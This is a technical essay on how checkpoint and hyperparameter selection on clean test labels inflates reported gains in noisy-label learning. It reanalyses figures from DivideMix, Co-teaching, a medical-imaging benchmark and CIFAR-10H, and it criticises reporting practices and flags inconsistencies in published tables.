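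Tuning inflates the best score more, because separately trained networks disagree more than checkpoints from the same run. If 20 equally good networks are each trained with different settings, and any two differ on 12% of 10,000 test images, the best score is about 0.5 points too high. For 20 checkpoints that differ on 2%, it is about 0.2 points too high. A researcher who tries 20 settings for a new method and only one for each older method gives the new method this unfair advantage.

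### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

A researcher with a clean test set can measure sampling luck by splitting the set at random, finding the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the first half, and measuring that checkpoint on the second half, which played no part in the choice. The drop in accuracy estimates the luck. In the example from the start of this section, the winning checkpoint might score 91.2% on the first half and 90.6% on the second. The estimated luck is then 0.6 points on a half-sized test set, or about 0.4 points on the full one. If the checkpoint chosen by noisy validation scores 89.5% on the second half, the regret is 1.1 points.

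A single split is too imprecise to estimate the luck. With 5,000 images in each half, the difference between one model's two scores has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is as large as the luck. The researcher therefore has to swap the halves, repeat the split many times and average over several runs. The estimate is also slightly high, because the checkpoint that scores highest on the first half is not always truly the best one.

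### Leakage in 2,047 datasets

Choosing a checkpoint on the test set is one form of leakage, in which information from the test data influences the model or the choice of model. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared several forms on 2,047 two-class tabular datasets with a median of about 1,900 rows. For each dataset, Roth ran five-fold cross-validation twice with the same folds and random seed, once correctly and once with a single deliberate mistake, and measured the difference in AUC. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

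| Mistake | Average change in AUC | Datasets with an increase |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling the features using all the data | 0.000 | |
| Principal component analysis on all the data | +0.001 | |
| Scaling, encoding and component analysis together | −0.007 | |
| Early stopping on test data | +0.008 | 76% |
| Best of ten configurations on test data | +0.040 | 92% |
| Best of ten random seeds | +0.045 | 92% |

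In Roth's main comparison, none of the nine preprocessing mistakes raised AUC by more than a thousandth or so, although textbooks warn about fitting preprocessing steps on all the data. Selecting on test data raised AUC far more. Selection uses the test labels directly, whereas a computed mean or scale doesn't use them and depends little on any single test row.

Roth also divided the effect of picking the best configuration into sampling luck and real differences between configurations. The method assumes that different random seeds produce equally good models, so it counts any gain from picking the best seed as luck. By this method, luck made up 94% of the effect with 1,000 rows but only 10% with 10,000, which fits the rule that more test data reduces luck but not real differences. However, the real differences here are not selection regret, because Roth's correct procedure picked a configuration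 at random, and a validation set separate from the test set would have found many of the better configurations.

The exact percentages are doubtful for other reasons too. Luck should shrink with the square root of the number of rows, so the gain from picking the best seed should have fallen from 0.059 with 2,000 rows to about 0.037 with 5,000. It fell to 0.007 instead, and the larger sizes used a different group of datasets. In another experiment, picking the best of ten seeds gained only 0.016 with random forests and nothing with logistic regression. If 0.016 is the right measure of luck for a typical dataset, luck explains 40% of the 0.040, rather than the 90% that Roth gives.

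The comparison also has a bias that Roth does not explain well. When the leaky procedure had only one configuration to choose from, its AUC was on average 0.021 lower than the correct procedure's. Roth attributes this to chance, but with 2,047 datasets the difference is about 25 standard errors from zero. The two procedures must therefore differ in some other way, and the true effect of picking the best of ten could be nearer 0.06 than 0.04. A test in which Roth picked the best of several algorithms has a similar problem. The inflation was 0.013 with one, five or eleven candidates, and selection cannot have caused it when there was only one. The test does suggest that extra candidates add little inflation when their errors are highly correlated.

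Early stopping on test data is the closest match to reporting B, and it has a modest effect of 0.008. This probably understates the problem for noisy labels. Roth tested no neural networks and added no label noise, so there was no collapse in accuracy after the best epoch that stopping on test data could avoid. In the MNIST runs with 40% noise, choosing the epoch with test labels gives accuracy 30 points higher than keeping the last epoch, and almost all of that gain is real.

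### What well-known papers reported

According to Ma and colleagues, most studies of noisy labels report B or the average over the last few epochs (L). Chen and colleagues add that many experiments on CIFAR-10 tune their hyperparameters on 10,000 clean images, the same number as in its test set. The practice varies across the original papers.

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, trained two networks, each on the examples for which the other had the smallest loss, because those examples are more likely to have correct labels. The main setting is the share of examples to drop, which they set to the true noise rate. They mention that a validation set could be used to estimate the rate when it is unknown, but describe no such set in their experiments.

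*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) also uses two networks. It splits the training set into examples whose labels are probably correct and examples whose labels are probably wrong, then discards the second group's labels and trains on those images as unlabelled data. Li and colleagues chose the weight given to the unlabelled images from 0, 25, 50 and 150 for each noise setting on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using "a small validation set". They do not state whether that set's labels were clean.

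Some later work selects checkpoints on held-out data. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) keeps 10% of Clothing1M's noisy training data for validation. *Moment-Guided Optimizers for Noisy Deep Learning* (Koyun, 2026) holds out 5,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images to compare optimisers.

| Work | Checkpoint behind the reported accuracy | Basis for the settings |
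|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Average of the last ten of 200 epochs | True noise rate |
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR | Best on the test set, and average of the last ten of 300 epochs | Small validation set, kind of labels not stated |
| Li and colleagues, Clothing1M | Not stated | One group of settings, shared with WebVision |
| *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Clothing1M | Best on noisy validation labels | Noisy validation labels |
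| Koyun | Best on validation labels, kind not stated | Same step size for all the Adam variants; a separately tuned one for SGD |

"Best" can also refer to different measures. In the results of Li and colleagues, it means B, while in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, it means validation-selected accuracy (V). Placing the two columns side by side would compare B, which needs clean labels, with V, which doesn't.

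Koyun's figure is V if the validation images had noisy labels, and the result of oracle selection if they had clean ones. Either is possible, because the validation images came from the original training set and the noise is described only as affecting a fraction of the "training labels". The main comparison, a gain of 1.4 points over the AdamW optimiser at 40% noise, uses the same selection rule for both optimisers, so it would be biased only if clean labels helped one more than the other.

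*Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) is an early example of tuning without clean labels. Chen and colleagues list it among the few papers that tuned hyperparameters on noisy validation labels. It defines the loss as (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the predicted probability of an example's recorded class. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, which learns quickly but gives a lot of weight to examples with low p. At q = 1 it treats all examples more equally, which resists wrong labels but slows learning. A second version ignores examples with p below a threshold, which Zhang and Sabuncu set to 0.5 because they "observed" that it worked well. The word "observed" doesn't show which labels they used to judge this.

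Luck and regret can contribute very different amounts to the gap between B and L, as the figures published by Li and colleagues show. On CIFAR-10 with a nominal 50% symmetric noise, B was 79.4% and L was 57.9% for ordinary cross-entropy training. Even if all 300 checkpoints had been independent and equally good, luck would have added only about 1.2 points, so at least 20 of the 21.5 points were real accuracy lost by the last epochs. For DivideMix, B was 94.6% and L was 94.4%, and luck could explain the whole 0.2-point difference.

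Comparing methods whose checkpoints were chosen in different ways is another problem. For Clothing1M, Li and colleagues copied the results of older methods from the original papers, which may have chosen their checkpoints differently. *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation* (2021) holds out 10% of the CIFAR training images to pick the best model, and warns that its results may therefore differ from those in the original papers.

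### The clean labels of Clothing1M

Clothing1M should be a more realistic test than CIFAR with artificial noise. Its labels come from the text around photographs on shopping websites, and about 38% of them are wrong. Papers describe its clean labels differently. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025) mentions only 10,000 test images with verified labels. *CleanNet* (2017) lists three clean sets of 50,000, 14,000 and 10,000 images, and *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) identifies them as training, validation and test sets.

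The larger account is right. *An Ensemble Noise-Robust K-fold Cross-Validation Selection Method for Noisy Labels* (2021) gives the same sizes for the validation and test sets, although it uses only the test images. Chen and colleagues used both sets and describe this as the standard setting. The sets exist, and studies differ only in which ones they mention or use.

Researchers who write that they "did not use the clean training data" may therefore still have used 14,000 clean labels to choose their checkpoint and settings. That is 1,000 for each of the 14 classes, far more than most people with a noisy dataset would have. The validation images are separate from the test images, so choosing the checkpoint does not inflate the reported accuracy through sampling luck. But someone without clean labels may be unable to reach that accuracy, because the checkpoint was chosen with them. Chen and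 colleagues found that noisy validation labels worked as well as clean ones for choosing a checkpoint in ordinary cross-entropy training, but tuning many settings on the clean set could have a larger effect.

Researchers can also use clean labels to model the noise, by comparing the two labels of images that are in both the noisy set and a clean set. *CleanNet* obtains 25,000 such comparisons for training and 7,000 for validation. *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* notes that forward correction, one of the methods it compares, needs images with both kinds of label to estimate its transition matrix.

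Knowing the noise rate can also give a method a hidden advantage. The method in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* normally estimates how many labels are wrong, but its estimate for Clothing1M was inaccurate in preliminary experiments, so the researchers gave it the known rate of 38%. They also trained on all the labelled examples, including those the method had marked as wrong, because this "yielded better performance". Anyone applying the method to a new dataset would have to make both decisions without a published noise rate or a clean test set.

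### How the last epochs can depend on test labels

Reporting L avoids picking an epoch on the test set, and averaging several epochs smooths out some of the chance variation between them. But L depends on the training recipe, which may itself have been chosen using the test set. If a researcher sees test accuracy peak at epoch 5 and then publishes results for a five-epoch run, the reported L is effectively B.

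Other settings can matter just as much. Han and colleagues varied the share of examples that co-teaching drops and reported L on MNIST for each value.

| Share dropped | Pair noise, 45% | Symmetric noise, 50% | Symmetric noise, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × noise rate | 66.7% | 75.9% | 94.9% |
| 0.75 × noise rate | 77.9% | 82.0% | 96.3% |
| 1 × noise rate | 87.6% | 91.3% | 97.3% |
| 1.25 × noise rate | 97.9% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
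| 1.5 × noise rate | 69.5% | 79.4% | 99.4% |

In their main comparison, they dropped a share equal to the noise rate, which they acknowledge may not be the best choice. If they had picked the setting by test accuracy, L's accuracy under pair noise would have risen by 10.3 points. Nearly all of that gain would have been real rather than luck, since the standard error of each score on 10,000 images is at most about half a point. But it would have been found using clean labels, and the reported figure would appear to involve no selection.

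A practitioner might have found the better setting using only noisy labels. Under 45% pair noise, predicting the class that the noise flips the label to, instead of the true class, lowers the chance of matching the noisy label by only 10 percentage points. If all the mistakes were of this kind, the lead of 10.3 points would shrink to about 1 point on noisy labels. With 6,000 held-out examples, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.45 points, so noisy validation would probably have picked the better setting. Under 50% symmetric noise, the lead of 7.3 points would shrink to 3.2, which is easy to detect.

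Methods that suppress memorisation make L look safer than it is. Early-learning regularisation, which Liu and colleagues proposed, adds the following term to the ordinary loss:

(λ/n) Σᵢ log(1 − ⟨pᵢ, tᵢ⟩)

Here n is the number of training examples, pᵢ contains the predicted probabilities for example i, and tᵢ is a target based on the network's earlier predictions. The product ⟨pᵢ, tᵢ⟩ is large when the two agree, which lowers the loss, so training encourages the network to keep what it learned before memorisation began. If this works, accuracy no longer collapses at the end of the run, and the choice of epoch matters less. But the user has to choose λ, which sets the strength of the term. If λ is too small, the network still memorises wrong labels, and if it is too large, the network keeps its early mistakes. Tuning λ on clean test labels would also be oracle selection, even if those labels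 were not used to choose an epoch.

### B as a measure of what a method could reach

Ma and colleagues describe B as "the upper bound of model capacity". The argument for reporting B is that a training method and a stopping rule are separate contributions. A method that produces an excellent checkpoint is an advance even if nobody can yet find that checkpoint without clean labels, and a better stopping rule might find it later.

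The best clean test accuracy works well for showing that a method is poor, because choosing the best epoch can only raise the reported accuracy. If that accuracy is still low, it is strong evidence that no stopping rule would have produced a good result from that run. For example, Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network on CIFAR-100 with clean labels and mean absolute error, which is their loss at q = 1 up to a constant factor. Its highest test accuracy in 2,000 epochs was 38.3%, a level that cross-entropy passed within seven epochs. The same reasoning applies to the CIFAR-10 runs of Yuan and colleagues with 60% instance-dependent noise, where the best checkpoint reached only 46.8%.

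A high B is weaker evidence. Other settings of the same method may do better, so B isn't an upper bound for the method. For example, Co-teaching can reach 97.9% when the share of examples it drops is slightly larger than the noise rate, but we couldn't infer this from its result when the two are equal. B may also be unattainable, because chance in the test sample can raise it above the true accuracy of every checkpoint in the run.

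Luck can also distort a ranking. Suppose two methods both have a true accuracy of 70% throughout their last 100 epochs, and the test set has 1,100 images. If any two checkpoints of the steadier method differ on 2% of the images, its B is about 0.8 points too high. If any two checkpoints of the more erratic method differ on 20%, its B is about 2.4 points too high. The erratic method would then appear better by 1.6 points, although the two are equally accurate. If its true accuracy also rises and falls between epochs, its advantage in B grows, because B counts only the highest peak.

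Whether a rule that uses no clean labels can come close to B depends on the noise. In the MNIST runs with up to 60% symmetric noise, noisy validation chose checkpoints within about half a point of the best, so B was a good estimate of the accuracy a practitioner would get. But when Burns and colleagues trained strong language models on a weaker model's labels, stopping on those labels captured only a third of the gain from stopping on true labels. A method with a B of 94% and a regret of 4 points gives a practitioner 90%, while one with a B of 92% and a regret of half a point gives 91.5%, so a reader who sees only B would choose the worse method.

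## How claimed gains change under honest selection

Papers on noisy labels usually report a gain, which is the accuracy of a new method minus that of plain cross-entropy training. The choice of checkpoint affects both accuracies. If plain training loses 20 points after its best epoch and the new method loses only 2, a comparison at the last epoch adds 18 points to the gain. In general,

gain by L = gain by V + (V − L for plain training) − (V − L for the new method).

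A method can therefore look much better than the plain network at the last epoch just because its accuracy declines less. Anyone with a noisy validation set could have avoided most of the plain network's decline by keeping an earlier checkpoint.

### A benchmark with all three accuracies

This calculation is possible with LNMBench, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues that reports B, V and L for plain training and ten noisy-label methods. It covers seven collections of medical images. Four have artificial label noise at rates of 20%, 50% and 90%: PathMNIST (colorectal tissue in nine classes), DermaMNIST (skin lesions), BloodMNIST (blood cells) and OrganCMNIST (organs in CT scans). All four have versions with instance-dependent noise, and PathMNIST also has one with symmetric noise. The other three collections have real label errors. DRTiD and Kaggle DR+ contain retinal photographs graded for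 diabetic damage, and CheXpert contains chest X-rays with labels that a program extracted from radiologists' reports. Every method used a 50-layer residual network and three random seeds, and L is the average over the last five epochs.

The methods take four approaches. SCE adds a loss term that tolerates wrong labels, and CDR limits how much it updates the weights that seem to fit them. T-Revision and VolMinNet estimate the transition matrix. Co-teaching, Co-teaching+, CoDis and JoCoR train two networks, mainly on examples with a small loss. DISC and DivideMix also separate the examples they trust from the rest, but they still train on the rest, with new labels or without labels.

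The table shows gains in percentage points over plain training on PathMNIST with 50% noise. The first row gives the accuracy of plain training itself.

| Method | Symmetric: B | Symmetric: V | Symmetric: L | Instance-dependent: B | Instance-dependent: V | Instance-dependent: L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| SCE | +0.8 | +1.3 | +6.6 | +13.7 | +14.0 | −0.3 |
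| CDR | +1.3 | +2.0 | +5.7 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +2.6 |
| Co-teaching | −1.0 | −5.3 | +30.5 | +15.3 | +13.3 | +30.0 |
| DISC | 0.0 | −2.6 | +38.3 | +10.2 | +7.8 | +25.6 |
| DivideMix | +1.4 | −2.8 | +39.0 | +15.7 | +12.0 | +25.8 |

With symmetric noise, co-teaching beats plain training by 30.5 points in the last epochs (L) but trails it by 5.3 points at the validation-selected checkpoint (V). Between V and L, plain training fell by 40.7 points and co-teaching by only 4.9. Co-teaching's entire lead under L comes from this smaller drop. A practitioner who held out some noisy labels to choose a checkpoint would have had no reason to use co-teaching here.

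Under instance-dependent noise, by contrast, DivideMix's gain remains large, though it shrinks from 25.8 points by L to 12.0 by V. Even the best checkpoint of plain training reached only 76.6%, so early stopping could not have matched DivideMix.

Accuracy at the last checkpoint (L) can also hide a gain. Under instance-dependent noise, SCE reached 90.4% at the checkpoint selected by noisy validation (V), 14 points above plain training, then fell to 56.2% by the end of the run. Ma and colleagues conclude that regularisation methods such as SCE and CDR work only when there is little noise, but this holds only for people who keep the last checkpoint. By V, CDR and SCE were the two most accurate methods at 50% symmetric noise, and SCE was the most accurate at 50% instance-dependent noise.

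### Average gains over plain training

Every method collapsed at 90% noise, so the next table shows gains averaged with equal weight over the remaining 13 settings. Ten of these have artificial noise at 20% or 50%, and the other three have real errors.

| Method | Gain by B | Gain by V | Gain by L |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | +3.8 | +3.0 | −0.1 |
| DivideMix | +1.9 | +2.5 | +6.1 |
| CDR | +1.2 | +1.3 | +3.0 |
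| Co-teaching | +1.0 | +0.1 | +8.1 |
| DISC | +1.3 | 0.0 | +8.4 |
| CoDis | +0.7 | −0.3 | +6.5 |
| Co-teaching+ | −3.2 | −3.0 | +0.7 |
| JoCoR | −2.7 | −3.4 | −2.5 |
| VolMinNet | −4.2 | −5.3 | −3.6 |
| T-Revision | −4.9 | −6.7 | −5.8 |

DISC and co-teaching show the largest gains over plain training when accuracy is taken from the last epochs (L), but almost none when the checkpoint is selected on noisy validation labels (V). Switching from L to V raised the accuracy of plain training by 8.8 points on average, but that of co-teaching by only 0.9. Early stopping and co-teaching largely solve the same problem, so a network trained with one benefits much less from the other.

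For nearly every method, B is closer to V than L is. B overstates what a practitioner can get from each method, but it also overstates plain training, so most of the excess cancels when one score is subtracted from the other to get the gain. Plain training scored 1.8 points lower under V than under B, and the ten other methods scored 2.4 points lower on average. In this benchmark, choosing every checkpoint on the test set distorted the gains much less than always keeping the final checkpoint.

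### Whether V would change the ranking

Ma and colleagues rank the methods by L. They average L within each of the three kinds of noise (symmetric, instance-dependent and real), then average the three results. The same calculation with V and B gives the following accuracies, with ranks in brackets.

| Method | L | V | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching | 55.2% (1) | 55.9% (5) | 60.3% (7) |
| DISC | 54.4% (2) | 55.2% (7) | 60.7% (6) |
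| CDR | 53.4% (3) | 59.0% (2) | 62.1% (3) |
| SCE | 53.2% (4) | 59.6% (1) | 63.3% (1) |
| DivideMix | 53.1% (5) | 58.4% (4) | 61.3% (4) |
| CoDis | 52.9% (6) | 54.8% (10) | 60.9% (5) |
| Co-teaching+ | 52.8% (7) | 54.6% (11) | 58.0% (10) |
| Plain training | 50.7% (8) | 58.6% (3) | 62.3% (2) |
| JoCoR | 48.9% (9) | 55.2% (8) | 59.5% (9) |
| VolMinNet | 48.4% (10) | 55.5% (6) | 59.7% (8) |
| T-Revision | 47.2% (11) | 55.0% (9) | 57.8% (11) |

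Ranking by V instead of L moves plain training from eighth place to third and co-teaching from first to fifth. Seven of the ten methods beat plain training under L, but only SCE and CDR do under V, by 1.0 and 0.4 points. Gaps that small could easily reverse with new random seeds, so the order of the top four is uncertain. Co-teaching trails plain training by a larger margin, 2.7 points, but that margin depends on how the collections are weighted. The three collections with real errors, where co-teaching did badly, make up a third of the total.

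All the methods failed at 90% noise, so their results there mostly reflect chance. Without those results, plain training ranks eighth by L and fourth by V, while co-teaching ranks second by L and fifth by V. The main change in the ranking therefore does not come from the 90% noise settings.

### Real labelling errors

The results are least favourable to the noisy-label methods when the label errors are real. Averaged over DRTiD, Kaggle DR+ and CheXpert, plain training beats all ten methods by both V and B, and by L it is third, behind SCE and CDR. The table also includes MedSSL, a modified version of DISC that Ma and colleagues developed after seeing how the original methods failed on these data. MedSSL softens the labels at the start of training, adds a term from SCE's loss and sets a separate confidence threshold for each class so that rare classes are not discarded as noise.

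| Gain over plain training | DRTiD: B | DRTiD: V | DRTiD: L | All three: B | All three: V | All three: L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | −2.6 | −4.3 | +9.7 | −0.4 | −0.7 | +4.4 |
| CDR | −7.4 | −6.8 | +4.4 | −2.9 | −1.7 | +2.5 |
| DivideMix | −7.8 | −6.6 | −5.3 | −6.9 | −2.4 | −10.9 |
| Co-teaching | −13.3 | −22.5 | −8.1 | −9.0 | −8.5 | −4.4 |
| DISC | −13.3 | −15.1 | −1.1 | −10.6 | −9.7 | −6.1 |
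| DISC with MedSSL | +1.2 | −1.1 | +10.8 | +0.5 | +2.5 | +5.8 |

Ma and colleagues state that the modified DISC achieves the highest accuracy on all three collections. This is true under L. Under V, it is ahead on Kaggle DR+ and CheXpert but slightly behind plain training on DRTiD, and most of its average gain comes from CheXpert, where it is 6.9 points ahead. Under B, it leads only on DRTiD.

That lead is uncertain because the test set may be small. Most of the B and V figures for CheXpert are multiples of 1/137, which suggests only 137 test images. At 40% accuracy, the standard error of one such score is about 4 points. Running three seeds doesn't reduce the part of this error that comes from having so few images.

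The gains on DRTiD also show why the size of a method's advantage means little without the baseline's accuracy. SCE's accuracy hardly depends on the checkpoint (55.1% by V and 56.0% by L), but plain training reaches 59.4% by V and only 46.4% by L. Nearly all of the 14-point swing in SCE's gain therefore comes from the baseline.

### Where noisy validation chose badly

V is sometimes far below B, even with moderate noise. VolMinNet reached 59.5% accuracy on DRTiD, but the checkpoint selected by noisy validation scored 47.7%. Co-teaching lost 11.3 points under the same selection. Luck on the 1,100 test images could explain at most about 4 of those points. The validation set has only 400 images, and the same community health workers labeled both it and the training set, so sampling error and labeling errors shared with the training set could both have misled the selection.

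A small validation set can't be the main cause on BloodMNIST, which has 1,712 validation images. At 50% instance-dependent noise, T-Revision's best checkpoint had an accuracy of 79.8%, but noisy validation selected one with 62.4%. SCE lost 10.6 points. A likely reason is how Ma and colleagues generate this noise. The images' flip rates centre on 50%, so about half of the images are more likely to have a wrong label than the correct one. If nearly all of such an image's errors go to a single class, that class is its most probable label. The noise is then not class-preserving for that image, and noisy validation favours checkpoints that predict the wrong class for it.

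At 90% noise, this is true of almost every image. The table gives accuracies on BloodMNIST, averaged over plain training and the ten methods. Random guessing among its eight classes would give 12.5%.

| Noise rate | B | V | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, instance-dependent | 17.9% | 6.8% | 10.7% |

Selecting checkpoints by noisy validation gave worse results than keeping the last ones. All 11 selected checkpoints did worse than guessing, and the one for DISC had an accuracy of 1.9%. A network can be wrong that consistently only if it has learned something about the images, in this case which wrong label each kind of cell tends to get.

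Symmetric noise at 90% fails for a simpler reason, which is that the labels probably carry almost no information about the true class. With nine classes, symmetric noise removes all of that information at 88.9%. At 90%, the benchmark's formula gives the true class 10% of the labels and each wrong class 11.25%, so the slope relating noisy accuracy to clean accuracy is slightly negative. (The written description says that the random labels can include the true class, which would leave more correct labels, but the near-chance accuracies fit the formula better.) No selection rule could have produced a useful model from these runs. The highest B was 24.5%, from CoDis, and noisy validation selected a checkpoint with 2.3%.

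### How far to trust the benchmark's figures

Three seeds are too few to measure differences of this size precisely. On PathMNIST with 50% symmetric noise, co-teaching's V has a standard deviation of 5.0 points across runs, compared with 1.7 for plain training. The standard error of co-teaching's 5.3-point deficit is therefore about 3 points, so co-teaching may not be worse. Its 30.5-point gain by L has a standard error of about 1.2 points and is clearly real.

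Some of the published figures must be wrong or come from different runs. Neither V nor L can exceed B in the same run, but V does in six cases and L in two. Two of the V cases, with gaps of 0.01 and 0.05 points, could be rounding. But DivideMix on BloodMNIST with 50% noise has a V of 90.5% and a B of 85.0%, and co-teaching on OrganCMNIST with 90% noise has a V of 21.2% and a B of 11.1%. Plain training and T-Revision also have the same B and standard deviation on BloodMNIST with 90% noise, which looks like a copying error.

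The paper's text also contradicts its results in places. Ma and colleagues write that CDR's V and L differ by 15.45 points on DRTiD, but the published accuracies differ by 1.77. They also write that only SCE beats plain training there by L, although CDR, VolMinNet and Co-teaching+ do too. These errors make any single figure less reliable, but they are too few to account for the overall pattern. For instance, if DivideMix's B on BloodMNIST were at least as high as its V, its average gain by B would rise from 1.9 to 2.3 points.

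V is also only partly honest in this benchmark. The checkpoint was chosen using noisy labels, but the optimiser and step size came from each method's original paper, where they may have been tuned on clean labels. The methods derived from co-teaching also use the known noise rate. Ma and colleagues generated the instance-dependent noise with a classifier that had learned from the clean test images, so the training labels carry some information from the test set. This doesn't obviously favour any method, since they all receive the same labels.

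### A baseline trained for too long

The same effect appears when researchers fix the number of epochs in advance, even if they choose it without looking at the test set. A pilot study in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf et al., 2026) compared plain training with Mixup on CIFAR-10, with 25% symmetric noise in both the training and the validation labels. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportions, so an image that is 70% raven and 30% crow is labelled 70% "raven" and 30% "crow". This makes it harder for the network to memorise the label of any single image.

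| Length of training | Mixup's gain over plain training |
|---|---|
| 60 epochs for both | 1.8 points |
| 120 epochs for both | 5.9 points |
| 180 epochs for both | 7.2 points |
| Chosen for each run on validation data | 1.9 points |

All four gains are in accuracy on clean labels. Mixup's gain at 180 epochs is almost four times what a practitioner would get from it by choosing the training length sensibly. Hanselle and colleagues attribute most of the apparent gain to plain training continuing past its best point. At 60 epochs, the gain is close to what a sensibly chosen length gives, presumably because plain training had not yet lost much accuracy.

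An over-trained baseline can inflate a claimed gain far more than a lucky peak in test accuracy can. Suppose plain training peaks at 88% and ends at 80%, while Mixup peaks at 90% and ends at 87%. Mixup's gain is 2 points at the peaks and 7 at the end, even if luck affected none of these accuracies. In the pilot, over-training added 5.3 points to the gain at 180 epochs, whereas sampling luck on 10,000 test images usually adds less than one point.

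The pilot also suggests that stopping every run early, the obvious remedy, can favour the wrong configurations. Hanselle and colleagues ranked their configurations after 20 epochs and again after 180. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of −0.8, where −1 would be a complete reversal. Methods that hinder memorisation often slow ordinary learning too, so they can trail at first and lead later. This matters for tuning procedures such as successive halving, which trains many configurations briefly, drops the worst half, and continues with the rest. Hanselle and colleagues report that it would have discarded the eventual winner if it had made its cut before epoch 60 of 120.

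They responded by training every configuration for the full schedule and reporting the final model. This avoids discarding configurations that improve slowly at first, but when labels are noisy, it again compares them against an over-trained baseline. Their main image results use CIFAR-10 without added label noise, where the problem should be much smaller. With noisy labels, a fairer comparison would train every configuration to the end, then use noisy validation data to choose a stopping point for each, including the baseline.

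Picking a checkpoint from a long run is still not quite the same as choosing how long to train. In the main experiments, the step size stays high for most of the run and shrinks over the last fifth. Unlike a complete 60-epoch run, a checkpoint from epoch 60 of a 180-epoch run has not had this final phase, which usually raises accuracy. Comparing complete runs of several lengths gives each method the best chance to perform well, but it takes more computation.

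The pilot is small. Hanselle and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, so gains of 1.8 and 1.9 points are effectively the same. They also don't say how many configurations the correlation of −0.8 covers, so that figure is rough.

### Human labels on ordinary photographs

*When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* is one of the few studies that run the same methods under both clean and noisy selection on human-made labels. It uses CIFAR-10H, for which people relabelled the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The researchers trained on these images and tested on the 50,000 original training images. For each image they kept a wrong human label if there was one, so only 35.4% of the labels were correct.

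The table gives gains over plain training when both the epoch and the hyperparameters were chosen using noisy validation labels. It includes two other human-labelled datasets, CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, in which about 40% of the labels were wrong. In self-distillation, a network learns from the predictions of an earlier network. TRAM and approximate full marginalization (AFM) also use information about the annotators.

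| Method | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | −7.1 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| TRAM | +9.9 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| AFM | +9.0 | +1.4 | −0.4 |

On CIFAR-10H, self-distillation's gain changed from −7.1 points to +0.2 when the choices were made using clean validation labels. Honest selection can therefore make a method look harmful when it is about as good as plain training. In the medical benchmark, honest selection mostly removed gains that looked too large.

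Much of the 7.3-point change may be due to chance. *Pi-DUAL* (2023), which tests similar methods on the same data, holds out 400 images (4% of CIFAR-10H) for validation. If two models disagree on 30% of 400 images, the difference between their scores has a standard error of up to 2.7 points. Symmetric noise at this rate would shrink real differences to 28% of their size, so an error of 2.7 points on the noisy labels would correspond to almost 10 points of clean accuracy. In addition, self-distillation's reported standard deviation on CIFAR-10H is 0.0, which is hard to believe for five separate runs and may mean the figure comes from only one.

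TRAM and AFM kept gains of 9 to 10 points on CIFAR-10H under noisy selection. Neither gained much on CIFAR-10N or CIFAR-100N, where annotator information is available only as averages over batches of images. The selection rule was the same on all three datasets, so the quality of the annotator information better explains the difference.

*Pi-DUAL* uses noisy validation labels to choose the hyperparameters from a grid and then the epoch for every method it compares, and uses clean labels only to measure final accuracy. This is a good model for an honest comparison, but it includes no results under clean selection, so it can't show how much the selection rule matters. Using the same rule also doesn't guarantee that every method is tuned equally well. Pi-DUAL has one additional hyperparameter to tune, while most of the other methods have at least two, so they need a larger grid for equal coverage.

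*Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) points out that most papers on robust losses give all methods the same step size without explaining why, so readers can't tell whether a losing method would have won with proper tuning. The researchers reimplemented five earlier losses and gave each the same search budget as their own. In an additional experiment at 40% symmetric noise, they chose the settings by noisy validation accuracy, but they also made all the methods share the step size that suited plain training. Any difference from the main results could come from either change, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the validation labels.

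On Clothing1M, Chen and colleagues found that validation with noisy labels gave results comparable to validation with clean labels, both for plain training and for more advanced methods such as DivideMix. In an experiment by Bernhardt and colleagues, noisy labels reversed the ranking of two classifiers. Relabelling 10% of the validation set, starting with the images most likely to be mislabelled, reduced the bias.

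### Why there is no general figure for the shrinkage

Averaged over the ten methods and 13 settings of the medical benchmark, the gain over plain training is +2.1 points when checkpoints are chosen by L, −0.5 by B and −1.2 by V. Switching to V thus lowers the average gain by 3.3 points from L and by 0.7 from B. These averages come from one benchmark with one network design, and the effect of switching varies by method. Co-teaching loses 8 points in the switch from L to V, while SCE gains 3.

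A percentage would be even less useful because it depends on how long the baseline was trained, which is not a property of the method. Mixup's gain shrinks by 74% if the original comparison used 180 epochs, by 68% if it used 120, and not at all if it used 60. A percentage also has no clear meaning when a gain changes sign, as co-teaching's does on PathMNIST.

On this evidence, gains at the last epoch are likely to shrink most when plain training declines steeply after its peak and the new method does not. Li and colleagues' published results for DivideMix on CIFAR-10 with nominal 50% symmetric noise allow a rough check. DivideMix's gain over plain training was 36.5 points by L and 15.2 by B, so more than half of the gain by L came from the baseline's decline. The remaining 15.2 points are too large a gain to be due to chance. That gain would shrink further only if noisy validation chose worse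 checkpoints for DivideMix than for plain training, and it should choose well for both with symmetric noise at this rate.
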